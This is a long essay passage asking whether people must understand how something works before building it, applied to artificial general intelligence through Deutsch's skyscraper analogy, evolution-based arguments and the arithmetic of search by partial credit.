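# Must we understand how something works before we can build it?

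## The claim and its two comparisons: flying skyscrapers and missions to Mars

In 2012 the physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computation, published an essay in the online magazine Aeon about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He wrote that expecting such a machine before anyone understands in detail how it would work is "like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". exde601e's *Aeon Magazine* (2014), a short blog post on the essay, ends with that sentence.

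Deutsch was writing about AGI, but his sentence rests on a general view that people have to know how a thing works before they can build it. That is easier to believe of a suspension bridge than of bread, which people baked for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. People who argue about the matter also tend to run together three questions that may well have different answers: whether anyone can build a thing without understanding it, whether they can improve it, and whether they can trust it.

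### Deutsch: AGI is possible, but not by building higher

Deutsch thought physics guaranteed that AGI was possible. In the abridged version of his essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues from the universality of computation that a program on a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do, to any desired precision. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does. The argument establishes that such a program exists but doesn't help anyone find it.

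Deutsch saw no progress in six decades towards finding the program. He thought that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than the computing pioneer Alan Turing would have been. He thought the field lacked a theory of how minds create new explanations. In his view, this ability is what makes something a person, and he uses the term AGI only for a machine that has it. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (2024) borrows his phrase for such a machine, "universal explainer". Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that explanations come from conjecture and criticism, which means guessing and then looking for what is wrong with the guess. He concedes that accepting Popper's account would not by itself yield the program, but he says that without it a programmer cannot even begin to guess what the program has to do.

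The growing skyscraper stands for the other strategy, which is to keep improving existing programs. Deutsch wrote that better performance at present tasks would never add up to AGI, "no matter by how much", in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). His examples were chess programs and Watson, the IBM system that had beaten the best human player at the quiz show Jeopardy!. A grandmaster can explain why a knight was worth sacrificing and write a book about the game, but a chess program can do neither. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argued that such work leads away from generality. Chess has far too many possible continuations to search in full, he wrote, and every improvement since Turing's first design of 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to branches likely to end in checkmate. An AGI would have to be able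 to drop that goal in mid-game or invent another game. He also argued that nobody can specify or test for creativity in advance. The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he repeated this view in 2025 against a test proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Two of Deutsch's own remarks make his position less absolute than his famous sentence. First, he says the missing idea may be small. Humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so he infers that the information needed for it must fit into the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and he finds it plausible that a single idea stands in the way. AGI could therefore come soon, provided somebody has the idea. Second, in 2019 he considered evolving thinkers from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual environment. He objected that success would make this the most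 immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering. He did not say that it would fail, and he could hardly have said so, since he calls the evolution of our ancestors, which no theory guided, the only known case of thought starting up anywhere.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, disagreed with Deutsch and replied that the field had been held back by weak hardware, small budgets and the difficulty of making many complex components work together. (ArnoldIT reprints part of this reply and mistakenly credits it to the inventor Ray Kurzweil.) Goertzel added that the money should go to philosophers of mind if Deutsch is right, but to people who design and build large systems if he himself is right. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?*, a commentary on Deutsch's essay, raises the possibility that Deutsch most needs to rule out, that the practical work might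 come before the high theory.

### Benzon: Mars and the missing framework

Eight years later, William Benzon made a different comparison in a New Savanna blog post, *AGI and Superintelligence vs. Humans on Mars* (2020), which was about the quality of the debate. He wrote that people can argue usefully about sending a crew to Mars because astronauts have walked on the Moon and lived for months in orbit, robots have landed on Mars, and engineers have frameworks for comparing that experience with what the mission requires. They know the mechanical, chemical, thermodynamic and electronic principles of the devices involved, and a fair amount about keeping people alive and sane on the way.

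Benzon found nothing comparable for AGI. His example was machine translation. The systems of 2020 were impressive, but nobody would have trusted them with a legal document, and no evaluation of them could show in any detail what an adequate legal translator would need. Programs already played chess and Go better than people, but Benzon said nobody had any idea how to get from there to a machine that does everything one person can do.

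Benzon was a sceptic about AGI, but he concluded that nobody had strong arguments, himself included: "We're all just tap-dancing and hand-waving." He did not conclude that AGI was impossible or even far off. His claim is about forecasting, whereas Deutsch's is about building. Benzon's could be true and Deutsch's false, because people may stumble on something whose feasibility nobody could assess beforehand. Ignorance of the principles weakens the case that AGI is near just as much as it weakens the case that the current approach cannot lead to it.

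*Toward the Starting Line* (2017) had already reached a similar position from systems engineering. It points out that birds and planes fly differently, but the same theory, aerodynamics, covers both. Without an equally clear analytical or mathematical understanding of what people want from AGI, the question of whether it is feasible would probably stay wide open.

Benzon ended by asking which other projects are more like AGI than like a Mars mission, and how anyone could tell the difference. These are better questions than whether skyscrapers can fly, because history can help answer them.

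### Tree climbers, rockets and eggs

Comparisons of this kind are much older than Deutsch's essay. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made one in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a sceptical review of AI for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Two leading figures in the field had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus (1965) replied that, by this definition, a man who climbs a tree has made progress towards the Moon.

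Dreyfus supported the joke with evidence that game playing, problem solving and translation had all followed the same pattern of quick success on simple tasks, then diminishing returns. Government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on mechanical translation in ten years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who surveyed that work, judged that researchers had solved many problems but only the easiest ones, and that the few remaining were very hard. In 1960 a chess program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had been optimistic about it, lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus also drew a contrast like Benzon's. Around 1959, flight to the Moon was science fiction and a machine that could read print was supposedly five years off. By 1965 the Moon project was well under way, but a versatile print reader was still not in prospect.

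He then asked what a slowdown means. Researchers might be moving along a continuum, like a body accelerating towards the speed of light, where each gain in speed takes more energy than the last. Or they might face a discontinuity, like the climber at the top of the tree, where more climbing doesn't help. Bar-Hillel called overlooking the second possibility the "first step fallacy". Calling something a first step assumes that the last step exists and that the same path leads to it, and early success is not evidence for either assumption.

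The fallacy is real, but a discontinuity is hard to spot before you reach it, as chess shows. Dreyfus explained the poor chess programs of his day by saying that good players notice promising areas of the board through a kind of global awareness, which a program that counts out moves one by one lacks. Programs later beat grandmasters anyway, by methods that, as Deutsch himself stresses, are nothing like a grandmaster's. The slowdown in computer chess in the 1960s was not a discontinuity.

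The roboticist Rodney Brooks develops the Moon comparison in more detail in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares AI research since 1956 to early flight in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that was light enough for powered flight. Aircraft changed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects AI to have as large an effect. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improvement to a winged aircraft will make possible, because rockets work by different principles and equations.

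Brooks adds that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compares with the pull of the Earth. The answer depends on the size of the planet. For planets of equal density, surface gravity g grows in proportion to the radius R, and so does the speed needed for a low orbit, v = √(gR). Ignoring air resistance and other losses, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed u must start with e^(v/u) times its final mass. On Earth v is about 7.8 kilometres per second, so with an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second the ratio is about 7. On a planet of twice the diameter it would be about 49, and Brooks says today's rockets would probably fail there. On one of four times the diameter it would be about 2,400, so nearly the whole rocket would be fuel, and Brooks says chemical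 rockets might never be enough. Someone without these equations cannot tell which kind of planet they are on, and Brooks thinks AI researchers are in that position.

Brooks's conclusion is stronger than this allows, though. He says that we do not know what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like, but also that we surely know it will not be an improved version of the present one. The first claim makes it hard to be sure of the second. He says openly that he held the belief before he found the analogy. A reader commented under his post that the synthesis of organic molecules might be a better comparison. People once thought that living matter needed a special vital force, but chemists then made more and more of its components without any sudden leap.

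Alan Blackwell, in a passage of his book *Moral Codes* that Axbom (2024) quotes, reports the jibe that expecting fundamental change from more computing power is like expecting an aeroplane to lay an egg if it flies fast enough. Someone who climbs a tree to reach the Moon does at least get closer to it. But a faster aeroplane is no closer to laying an egg, and Deutsch's skyscraper is no closer to flying when it is built taller. These two comparisons are therefore harsher, because they imply that people are increasing the wrong quantity.

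### The argument in steps

Without the pictures, the reasoning behind Deutsch's sentence runs roughly as follows.

1. General intelligence comes from a particular way of working, which nobody yet understands in detail.
2. Existing AI systems do not work in that way.
3. A system does not start to work in a different way because it grows larger or gets better at what it already does.
4. So a machine will have general intelligence only if people design the right way of working and put it there.
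5. Nobody can design a way of working without first understanding it.
6. Therefore nobody will build an AGI before understanding in detail how it works.

The skyscraper comparison supports only step 3, and only for buildings. We can be sure of step 3 there because we understand towers and have a theory of how aeroplanes fly. Wings produce lift by moving through air, while a building stands still and extra floors only add weight. But according to step 1, we do not understand general intelligence. Anyone who accepts step 1 therefore has no theory from which to derive step 3 for AI systems, and has to support it in some other way, for instance with the record of what happened when people made such systems larger.

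Step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps either, because growth and deliberate design are not the only ways something can come to work differently. Evolution produced brains by varying organisms and keeping those that reproduced. Engineers can do something similar by search, generating candidate designs and keeping those that score better on a test. The dispute is mostly about whether search can find a way of working that nobody understands. If it can, step 4 is false and the conclusion does not follow, even if step 5 is true of everything people design by hand.

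### Three claims and four levels of understanding

"You must understand it before you can build it" may mean at least three things. The strong claim is that nobody can build a complex thing without first having a theory of how it works. Deutsch makes this claim about AGI, if we read his sentence literally. The moderate claim is that building without such a theory is possible but unlikely to succeed. The weak claim is that people can succeed without one, but will find the result harder to improve, repair, reproduce or trust. Refuting the strong claim does not refute the weak one, and examples of collapsed bridges used to defend the weak claim are not evidence for the strong one.

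"Understand" also needs defining, and bread can serve as the example throughout. A baker with recipe knowledge knows which steps produce the result but not why. She mixes flour, water and salt with a piece of yesterday's dough, waits until the lump has doubled in size, and bakes it. If the loaf comes out flat, she can start again or try changing something.

Suppose she keeps notes and finds that her dough takes two hours to rise in a kitchen at 20 °C and one hour at 30 °C. She has an empirical regularity, a measured relation that predicts results within the range she has tested but does not explain them. It will work well at 25 °C. If she extends it to 60 °C, she will expect the dough to rise in minutes. But the dough will not rise at all, because that much heat kills the yeast, and she could not have learned this from her notes.

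Knowing about the yeast means knowing the mechanism, or which parts do what and how they produce the result together. Yeast is a living fungus that feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Kneading wet flour forms a stretchy protein network called gluten, which traps the gas, and the heat of the oven then sets the structure. A baker who knows this can ask whether a flat loaf came from dead yeast or weak gluten. She can also see that rice flour, which forms no gluten, will need a substitute to hold the gas.

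The baker could calculate how much substitute to use, and whether the loaf will stand up, only from a governing theory, meaning general principles that builders can use to predict whether a new design will work. For bread, these would cover the growth of yeast, the flow of heat, and the strength of a foam as it stretches and sets. Hardly any bakers work from such a theory, but skyscraper designers do, and Benzon argues that planners of Mars missions do too.

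Whether the strong claim is trivial or bold depends on the level of understanding it requires. If knowing a recipe counts as understanding, the claim is true but uninteresting, since nobody bakes bread without knowing some steps. If it requires a governing theory, bread is a counterexample, unless a defender replies that bread is too simple to count, and then they must say what is complex enough. Deutsch's phrase "in detail" suggests that he requires at least an understanding of the mechanism. This is a natural requirement for a program that people write line by line, because the programmers have to decide what every part does.

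Deutsch's view of recipes complicates the scale. He holds that people cannot imitate a new and complex behaviour, such as making fire, without understanding what each part of it is for. A learner who sees someone cut a groove in a piece of wood has to guess the groove's purpose. On this view, people who follow recipes always understand something, although knowing that kneading is meant to make the dough rise is still much less than knowing about gluten.

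### When an argument by analogy is strong

All the comparisons above have the same form: two things share a feature, the first also has another feature, and so the second probably has it too. Such an argument depends on whether the shared feature causes the other one. Similarities that don't affect the result add no support, and a single difference can defeat the argument if it breaks the causal link. The argument is stronger when several dissimilar cases support the same conclusion, and when the person who chose them didn't yet know their outcomes. A modest conclusion also needs less support than a sweeping one, so an analogy may be good enough to show that something could happen but much too weak to show that it must.

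People generally need to know how something works to judge which of its features are relevant. If Anyone Builds It's *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways* uses the example of birds and planes. Someone who has learned how planes fly can see that light bones and flapping wings, which might have seemed essential, do not matter. Before the theory of flight, nobody could have sorted the facts about birds that way. People who use analogies for AGI are in the same position. They use them because they lack a theory, and without one they cannot check whether the analogies hold.

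Deutsch's skyscraper comparison is weak proof by these standards. It is one case, he picked it because everybody already knows the outcome, and he draws a sweeping conclusion from it. But it is an excellent illustration of how growth in one quantity can be irrelevant to a goal. Benzon's comparison does better because he uses it to support a more modest claim. He only needs to show a difference between two states of knowledge, which anyone can inspect, and he doesn't predict what builders will achieve.

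People who think we can build things without understanding them have their own favourite analogies, such as bread, which people made before they could explain it. These analogies risk survivorship bias, the error of judging a method by its remembered successes when its failures have been forgotten. Bakers passed on the doughs that rose, but nobody kept a list of the mixtures that spoiled, or of the crafts that people pursued for generations without result. The successes therefore show that building without theory sometimes works, but not how often. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of counting only failures. Dreyfus remarks that Bar-Hillel liked to collect unfulfilled prophecies about AI, and such a collection is no more representative than a list of inventions that happened to work.

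### What different kinds of evidence could show

The strong claim is that a complex thing cannot be made to work before anyone has a theory of it, so one clear counterexample would refute it. History can supply one if historians can establish what the builders knew at the time, which is often disputed. Arguments in principle could settle the matter without any history if they showed that the idea of building a mind without understanding it is incoherent, or that some blind process must be able to build one. But these arguments wouldn't show how long it takes.

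Evaluating the moderate claim requires success rates. We can use the mathematics of search to calculate how many trials blind variation requires, and how much that number falls when a test rewards partial success. Surveys of where inventions and medicines came from get closer to real frequencies, but a survey that counts only successes has survivorship bias, and one that ignores how much money and effort went into each approach is no basis for comparing them. Projects whose principles were known from the start are also a useful check. If some of them stall for decades, then knowing the governing theory is not enough for success, even if it is necessary.

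Testing the weak claim requires comparing people who understand a device with people who do not. Experimenters can do this directly by controlling what participants know and measuring whether they improve the device, but the device has to be simple enough for a laboratory. Engineering failures and lost techniques show the effects of ignorance at full scale, although a collapse usually has several causes and missing theory may be only one of them.

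The record of AI systems since 2012 is the most direct evidence, because Deutsch was writing about AI and made a prediction. How much it can settle depends on what AGI means. If AGI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, observers can check for it task by task. Deutsch requires a machine that creates new explanations and chooses its own problems, and he denies that any test of outputs could establish that. A system could therefore meet the ordinary definition without convincing him that it is an AGI.

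## Arguments in principle for and against the claim

Deutsch's skyscraper analogy only illustrates his view that nobody will stumble on AGI. He argues for that view on the grounds that programmers cannot specify what such a program should output, measure their progress towards it, or leave the work to simulated evolution. If he is right, search cannot replace design, and his conclusion follows.

### No list of right answers

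A customer can completely specify a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, because every input has one right output. In the full Aeon essay, Deutsch contrasts this with a request for a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps to hold galaxies together. If the customer supplies a list of acceptable explanations and the program prints one of them, it has produced nothing new, because the customer had already thought of it. Without the list, the programmers have no description of the output. Deutsch concludes that the program must have the right inner workings, and that writing those is the problem the programmers started with.

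The lack of a list doesn't rule out a specification. A customer can say what an explanation of dark matter has to achieve without having one. For instance, it must agree with the measured rotation of galaxies, which a computer can check. Checking an explanation is usually much easier than finding one. In principle, a program could generate hypotheses at random, work out what each implies and discard those that contradict the data, and its programmers would need no theory of creativity. It would be hopelessly slow, like a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves, but this is a problem of efficiency, which Go programs overcame.

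Deutsch would answer that agreement with data doesn't make something an explanation. A "theory" that lists the measured speed of every star agrees with the data perfectly. We can exclude it by also requiring brevity. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a mathematical version of this, weighting every program that could have produced the data so that shorter ones count more. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but it shows that people can at least write down a general standard for hypotheses without knowing which hypothesis is right. Deutsch denies that any fixed standard is enough. He holds that a thinker's objectives are ideas too, which the thinker creates and revises during the search. This is a fair description of scientists, but it doesn't follow that whatever process produces a scientist must also revise its own objectives.

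Deutsch also denies that a machine could acquire the ability by extrapolating from examples. He had seen thousands of dates, all beginning with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when they began with 20. A learner that had seen only the dates of the 1990s would have got this wrong, and more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Noting the date every second instead of every day gives 86,400 times as many observations but no better forecast. A learner that had also seen people count past 99 might well have got it right. The example therefore shows that a learner needs varied experience or suitable assumptions, but not that learning from experience cannot work.

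Popper's account also has a gap. Conscious Entities points out that someone who proceeds by conjecture and criticism still has to choose which conjectures to consider, out of a possibly infinite number. The blog's author thinks people simply recognise the promising ones, and that no set of rules could do this. To apply a rule, you must first recognise the things it covers, and if that took another rule, you would never finish. A reader replied that the regress could end in something hard-wired in the brain, and the author agreed that it probably ends in some kind of neural network. If so, the argument is a problem for people who hope to write a mind down as explicit rules, but much less of one for people who train networks, since they don't have to state the rules their networks follow.

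### Judging a half-finished mind

A machine may pass a test by the wrong means. Some animals can use a mirror to learn facts about themselves, which many people take as a sign of self-awareness. In the Oxford Martin School version of the essay, Deutsch says that software developers could easily program a computer to do the same, and that presumably nobody had bothered because the ability is trivial and fairly useless. A reader of Conscious Entities imagined a more extreme case, a machine that looks up its response to every possible input in one enormous table. It could pass any test of outputs, but the reader would not call it intelligent. Deutsch thinks that computer scientists who rely on such tests are behaviourists, who study minds only through stimulus and response. In a passage reproduced by exde601e, he finds it ironic that mainstream psychology has largely abandoned this approach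 while computer science has not.

The difficulty is worse for someone who wants to breed an AGI by simulated evolution, because every candidate needs a score. The obvious test is the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. Deutsch objects that the judge has to be able to think, so nobody could automate the test without already having an AGI. People could be the judges, and he considers a huge internet project in which an AI practises on them. But this assumes that a program that keeps the judge unsure for longer is closer to being a person. Deutsch sees no reason to expect that, and a chatbot might improve its score just by getting better at changing the subject.

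However, the judge only needs to give scores that are somewhat better than chance, which doesn't require the full ability. Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. But a judge can crudely score programs that attempt this by running a test program for a thousand steps. If it stops, every candidate that predicted it would run forever was wrong. This procedure lacks the ability it scores, but it could still help to breed candidates that are right more often. Candidates could also compete by producing hard cases for one another. Such partial scores may still lead to a dead end, which is Deutsch's worry about the chatbot.

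In his 2012 reply to Deutsch, Goertzel drew a comparison with a painter, who can produce a beautiful picture without a theory of beauty. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that makers must be able to define what they are making. But the painter can step back from a half-finished canvas and see whether the last few strokes helped. Deutsch agrees with Turing that we would know an AGI when we saw one, but says that this won't help anyone to create it. He expects that testing an AGI during its creation would be counterproductive, and compares it to a school that teaches disobedience and then sets an exam in it. So the two men disagree less about theory than about whether anyone can tell that an unfinished AGI is improving.

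Another reader of Conscious Entities described how engineers might avoid the question. They give up on AGI and build programs for particular tasks, then combine them and add a program that chooses which one to use. When it chooses wrongly, they notice that the chosen program sometimes solves a problem it was not designed for. So they let the mistakes continue and add another program to spot the useful ones. The story is hypothetical, but Deutsch's argument about judges doesn't rule it out, because the engineers test only how well the programs do ordinary tasks, not whether they are creative.

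### Natural selection had no theory

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Deutsch's view to language models. It compares the hope that a mind will appear as the models grow to the old belief in spontaneous generation, such as the belief that maggots came from meat. The comparison weakens Deutsch's case because, although maggots don't come from meat, life did come from lifeless matter, and minds later came from mindless organisms, without anybody designing them.

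One of Darwin's early critics saw what this implied and thought it absurd. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), quotes him as saying that, on Darwin's theory, "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", and that to make "a perfect and beautiful machine", "it is not requisite to know how ...". Dennett names the critic as Robert MacKenzie and gives the date as 1868, but he was evidently Robert Mackenzie Beverley. *Robert Mackenzie Beverley (1797/8–1868)*, an entry in Epsilon, a catalogue of nineteenth-century scientific letters, describes him as a poet and controversialist who attacked Darwin's theory anonymously. A library record dates his book, *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species*, to 1867.

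Dennett accepts this as an accurate summary of Darwin and says it is true. A cuckoo chick, for example, gets more food by pushing the other eggs out of the nest. The chick doesn't know why it does this, and natural selection involved no reasoning either. The larva of the caddis fly builds a food sieve that resembles a lobster trap, and there are good reasons for the shape of each. The trap's makers understood most of the reasons for its shape, although Dennett thinks some of its features may have come from centuries of blind trial and error.

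Dennett's *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (The Atlantic, 2012) credits both Darwin and Turing with discovering "competence without comprehension". His example from Turing is arithmetic. Before there were electronic computers, "computers" were people who did calculations, many of them with degrees in mathematics. Turing saw that a worker who follows sufficiently simple rules doesn't need to know what arithmetic is, so a machine could do the work. But somebody who understood addition had to write the rules. Turing's discovery is therefore no evidence that people can build something without understanding how it works, and the argument that they can has to rest on Darwin's discovery.

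Deutsch's own account of how people evolved undermines his argument about judges. He asks why brains capable of creating explanations evolved when our ancestors went hundreds of thousands of years with hardly any innovation. In a typical generation nobody benefited from new ideas, so new ideas cannot have been the advantage. He answers that the ability helped people preserve old ideas, because he thinks learning a skill by imitation takes the same creativity as inventing one. If so, an unthinking process that did not reward innovation produced the ability through a crude test of something else. Deutsch could reply that copying a complex skill already requires the ability to explain, so the test wasn't really of something else. But then success at an ordinary task that an observer can check does indicate the ability, and he has said that no such test exists.

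He also doubts that anyone has reproduced evolution's creativity on a computer. Programs that evolve a way for a robot to walk seem to be examples, but he suspects that the programmers unwittingly supply the ingenuity. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, a Substack essay, describes his proposed test, which is to feed such a program random numbers so that none of the programmer's knowledge gets in. He expected the program to fail, but conceded that success would overturn his assumptions. So he does not think logic alone can settle what artificial evolution can do.

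### How lucky was evolution?

Some authors draw a much stronger conclusion from evolution. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued along similar lines since 1976. Like Deutsch, he used a comparison with flight, but he drew the opposite conclusion from it, because birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly before people managed it.

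Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first is that a problem blind evolution solved cannot be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it too. Deutsch could accept this, because the engineers might solve it by first working out a theory. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast computers, which would be building without understanding. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this is practical. They estimate that even another century of improvement in computers at the usual pace would not provide enough computing power without huge gains in efficiency.

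Both arguments assume that human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, but survivorship bias makes our own existence poor evidence for that. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. Brains may improve along a smooth path, so that most planets with life eventually produce intelligence like ours, or it may take so much luck that only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In either case, everyone who evolves and asks how hard intelligence was to evolve will find that it evolved on their planet.

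Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, but a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of them and discover that your room is among the first ten. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist, which favours tails by a hundred to one. The two effects cancel out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

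On the first assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, since all evolved observers would find that they had evolved. If we add the second, it becomes practically certain that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce something like 10^1000 times as many observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who reasons this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if the ordinary evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. That is a great deal to conclude from our existence alone, so it seems wiser to ask what the ordinary evidence supports without the second assumption.

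Octopuses, crows and elephants are encouraging evidence that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of us, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolved observers were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, however unlikely it was to evolve, but they weren't bound to find it in octopuses or crows. These animals aren't evidence of how hard it was to evolve the first nervous system, which they all inherited, or to get from a crow's abilities to ours.

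The timing of evolution also suggests that most planets like ours never produce intelligence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably become too hot for life in roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did on Earth, we would probably have appeared sooner. It would be a strange coincidence if the usual time matched the lifetime of a planet, so it is probably far longer.

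But the same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Suppose that n hard steps had to happen in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable period T. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ, so of the planets that complete them within T, a fraction of about (t/T)ⁿ do so by time t. We appeared after about four fifths of the Earth's habitable period. If there were seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ or 21% of the successful planets would have been at least as early, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With twenty hard steps it would be about 1%, and with a hundred, about two in ten billion. Our evolution may therefore have depended on several very lucky steps, but not on a long series of them. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since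 our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

They conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but do not refute it, which seems right. The effects matter a lot for the moderate claim, that building without a theory is unlikely to succeed, but not for whether it is possible. If intelligence arose on one planet in 10^1000, it still arose there without anyone understanding it. A defender of the strong claim has to limit it to human builders, who have far less time and far fewer organisms to work with.

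### Teaching a machine and copying a brain

People might also educate a mind they do not understand. Deutsch says that creating an AGI is much more like raising a child than like other programming, and parents raise children without any theory of how thinking works. But parents start with a child whose brain already works, and a programmer doesn't.

Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which he expected to be fairly simple, and then teaching it. He remarked that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In defining his test, he had already chosen to allow a machine whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how it worked because they had used "a method which is largely experimental". Turing thus rejected the strong claim, but he gave no demonstration.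 According to Muehlenbein's *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, John von Neumann, another founder of computing, doubted that learning from a teacher would produce artificial intelligence and worked instead on complexity, probabilistic logic and machines that reproduce themselves.

Copying a brain would avoid the need for a child program. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined this proposal in 2008. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then simulate them on a computer. They would need to know how a single neuron works, but not how billions of them produce a thought. Deutsch's own argument from the universality of computation implies that an emulated brain would think even if nobody knew why.

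The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. Shulman and Bostrom, drawing on the 2008 work, estimate that simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. A human brain has just under 10^11 neurons, so simulating all of them would take about 10^14 operations per second with the simple model and 10^17 with the realistic one. The fastest computer of 2012 could perform 10^16. More detailed models need another thousand to ten thousand times as much. Without a theory of thought, nobody can say in advance which model is good enough. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that even successful models of neurons might have subtle flaws that matter. If the copy failed to think, its builders would have trouble telling whether the scan, the model of the neuron or something else was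 at fault. That difficulty supports the weak claim, that things built without understanding are harder to repair, but not the strong one.

### Ignorance or pessimism?

We are certain that a taller skyscraper will not fly because we know what makes things fly. A cloth bag full of hot air will fly if it is large enough, even though a small one stays on the ground. For a spherical bag of radius r, the lift grows with the volume, as r³, while the weight of the cloth grows with the surface area, as r². If each square metre of cloth weighs 0.25 kilograms and each cubic metre of hot air can lift 0.25 kilograms, the bag leaves the ground once its radius exceeds three metres. Someone who knew nothing about lift could not have told from small examples that size would make the bag fly but not the tower. Critics who expect that making AI systems larger will not make them intelligent need comparable knowledge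 about intelligence, which by Deutsch's own account nobody has.

Deutsch's best argument is that without a theory of how minds work, pessimism about building a mind is more reasonable than optimism. There are always many more ways of being wrong than right, he writes, and the space of ideas is far too large to search exhaustively. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe should not assume that the next guess has a 50% chance of opening it. The same would be true of programmers who don't know what a mind requires.

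This is a good argument against blind guessing, but a thief who hears a faint click whenever one dial is right will open the safe fairly soon without knowing the combination or how the lock works. Deutsch believes the search for AGI has no such feedback, because better scores need not mean that a program is closer to thinking. He is right that nobody should assume higher scores show progress, but to be confident that they don't, he would need to know how scores are related to thinking.

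His suggestion that a single idea may stand between us and AGI makes blind success seem more likely, since the thief might then have only one digit left to guess. But he infers this from the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, which shows at most how little needs adding to a chimpanzee. If intelligence requires four components and chimpanzees already have three, a machine with only the fourth would not be intelligent.

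Deutsch can also say that he knows something about minds, and ruling out a method often takes less knowledge than building something. People knew that stone towers would not fly long before they had a theory of wings, because they knew that heavy things fall unless something holds them up. Deutsch thinks Popper's philosophy similarly shows that minds must be free to change their own goals. He infers that programmers can't create an AGI by training a program to meet a fixed objective, because this removes the freedom that an AGI needs.

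If the philosophy is correct, it tells us what a finished mind must be like. Deutsch's argument works only if it also limits how that mind can be made, and evolution is a counterexample. Natural selection favours only organisms that leave descendants, yet it produced people, some of whom decide not to have children. A fixed standard of selection can therefore produce a creature with its own goals. This may be rare, and Deutsch has good reasons to say that nobody should count on it, but he has not shown that it cannot happen when programmers do the selecting.

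## Designs found by search: the mathematics and the experiments

A safe is far easier to open if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number. How much easier largely determines when search can replace theory, and we can calculate the difference with a small example.

### A design of 100 choices

Suppose that a design consists of 100 yes-or-no choices and that only one combination works. There are 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tested a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

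Now suppose a candidate earns a point for every right choice. A searcher starts with any candidate, reverses the first choice, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Then she does the same with the second choice, and so on. After about 100 trials she has the perfect design, although she may not know what any choice does. Natural selection, which produced minds without a designer, and the training of AI models both depend on partial credit of this kind.

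Parts often work only in combination, though. A key with four of its five notches cut correctly won't open the lock. Suppose the choices form 20 blocks of five, and a block scores a point only when all five choices are right. Each block has 2^5 = 32 possible settings, so 20 × 32 = 640 trials are enough to test every setting of every block, one block at a time.

This assumes that the searcher knows which choices belong together, which is a small piece of theory, but she can manage without it. She tests random designs until one scores a point, then reverses each choice in turn. If the score falls, that choice belongs to a finished block, so she restores it and keeps it fixed. She then randomises the remaining choices until the score rises again, and repeats the process. The whole search takes fewer than 1,200 trials on average.

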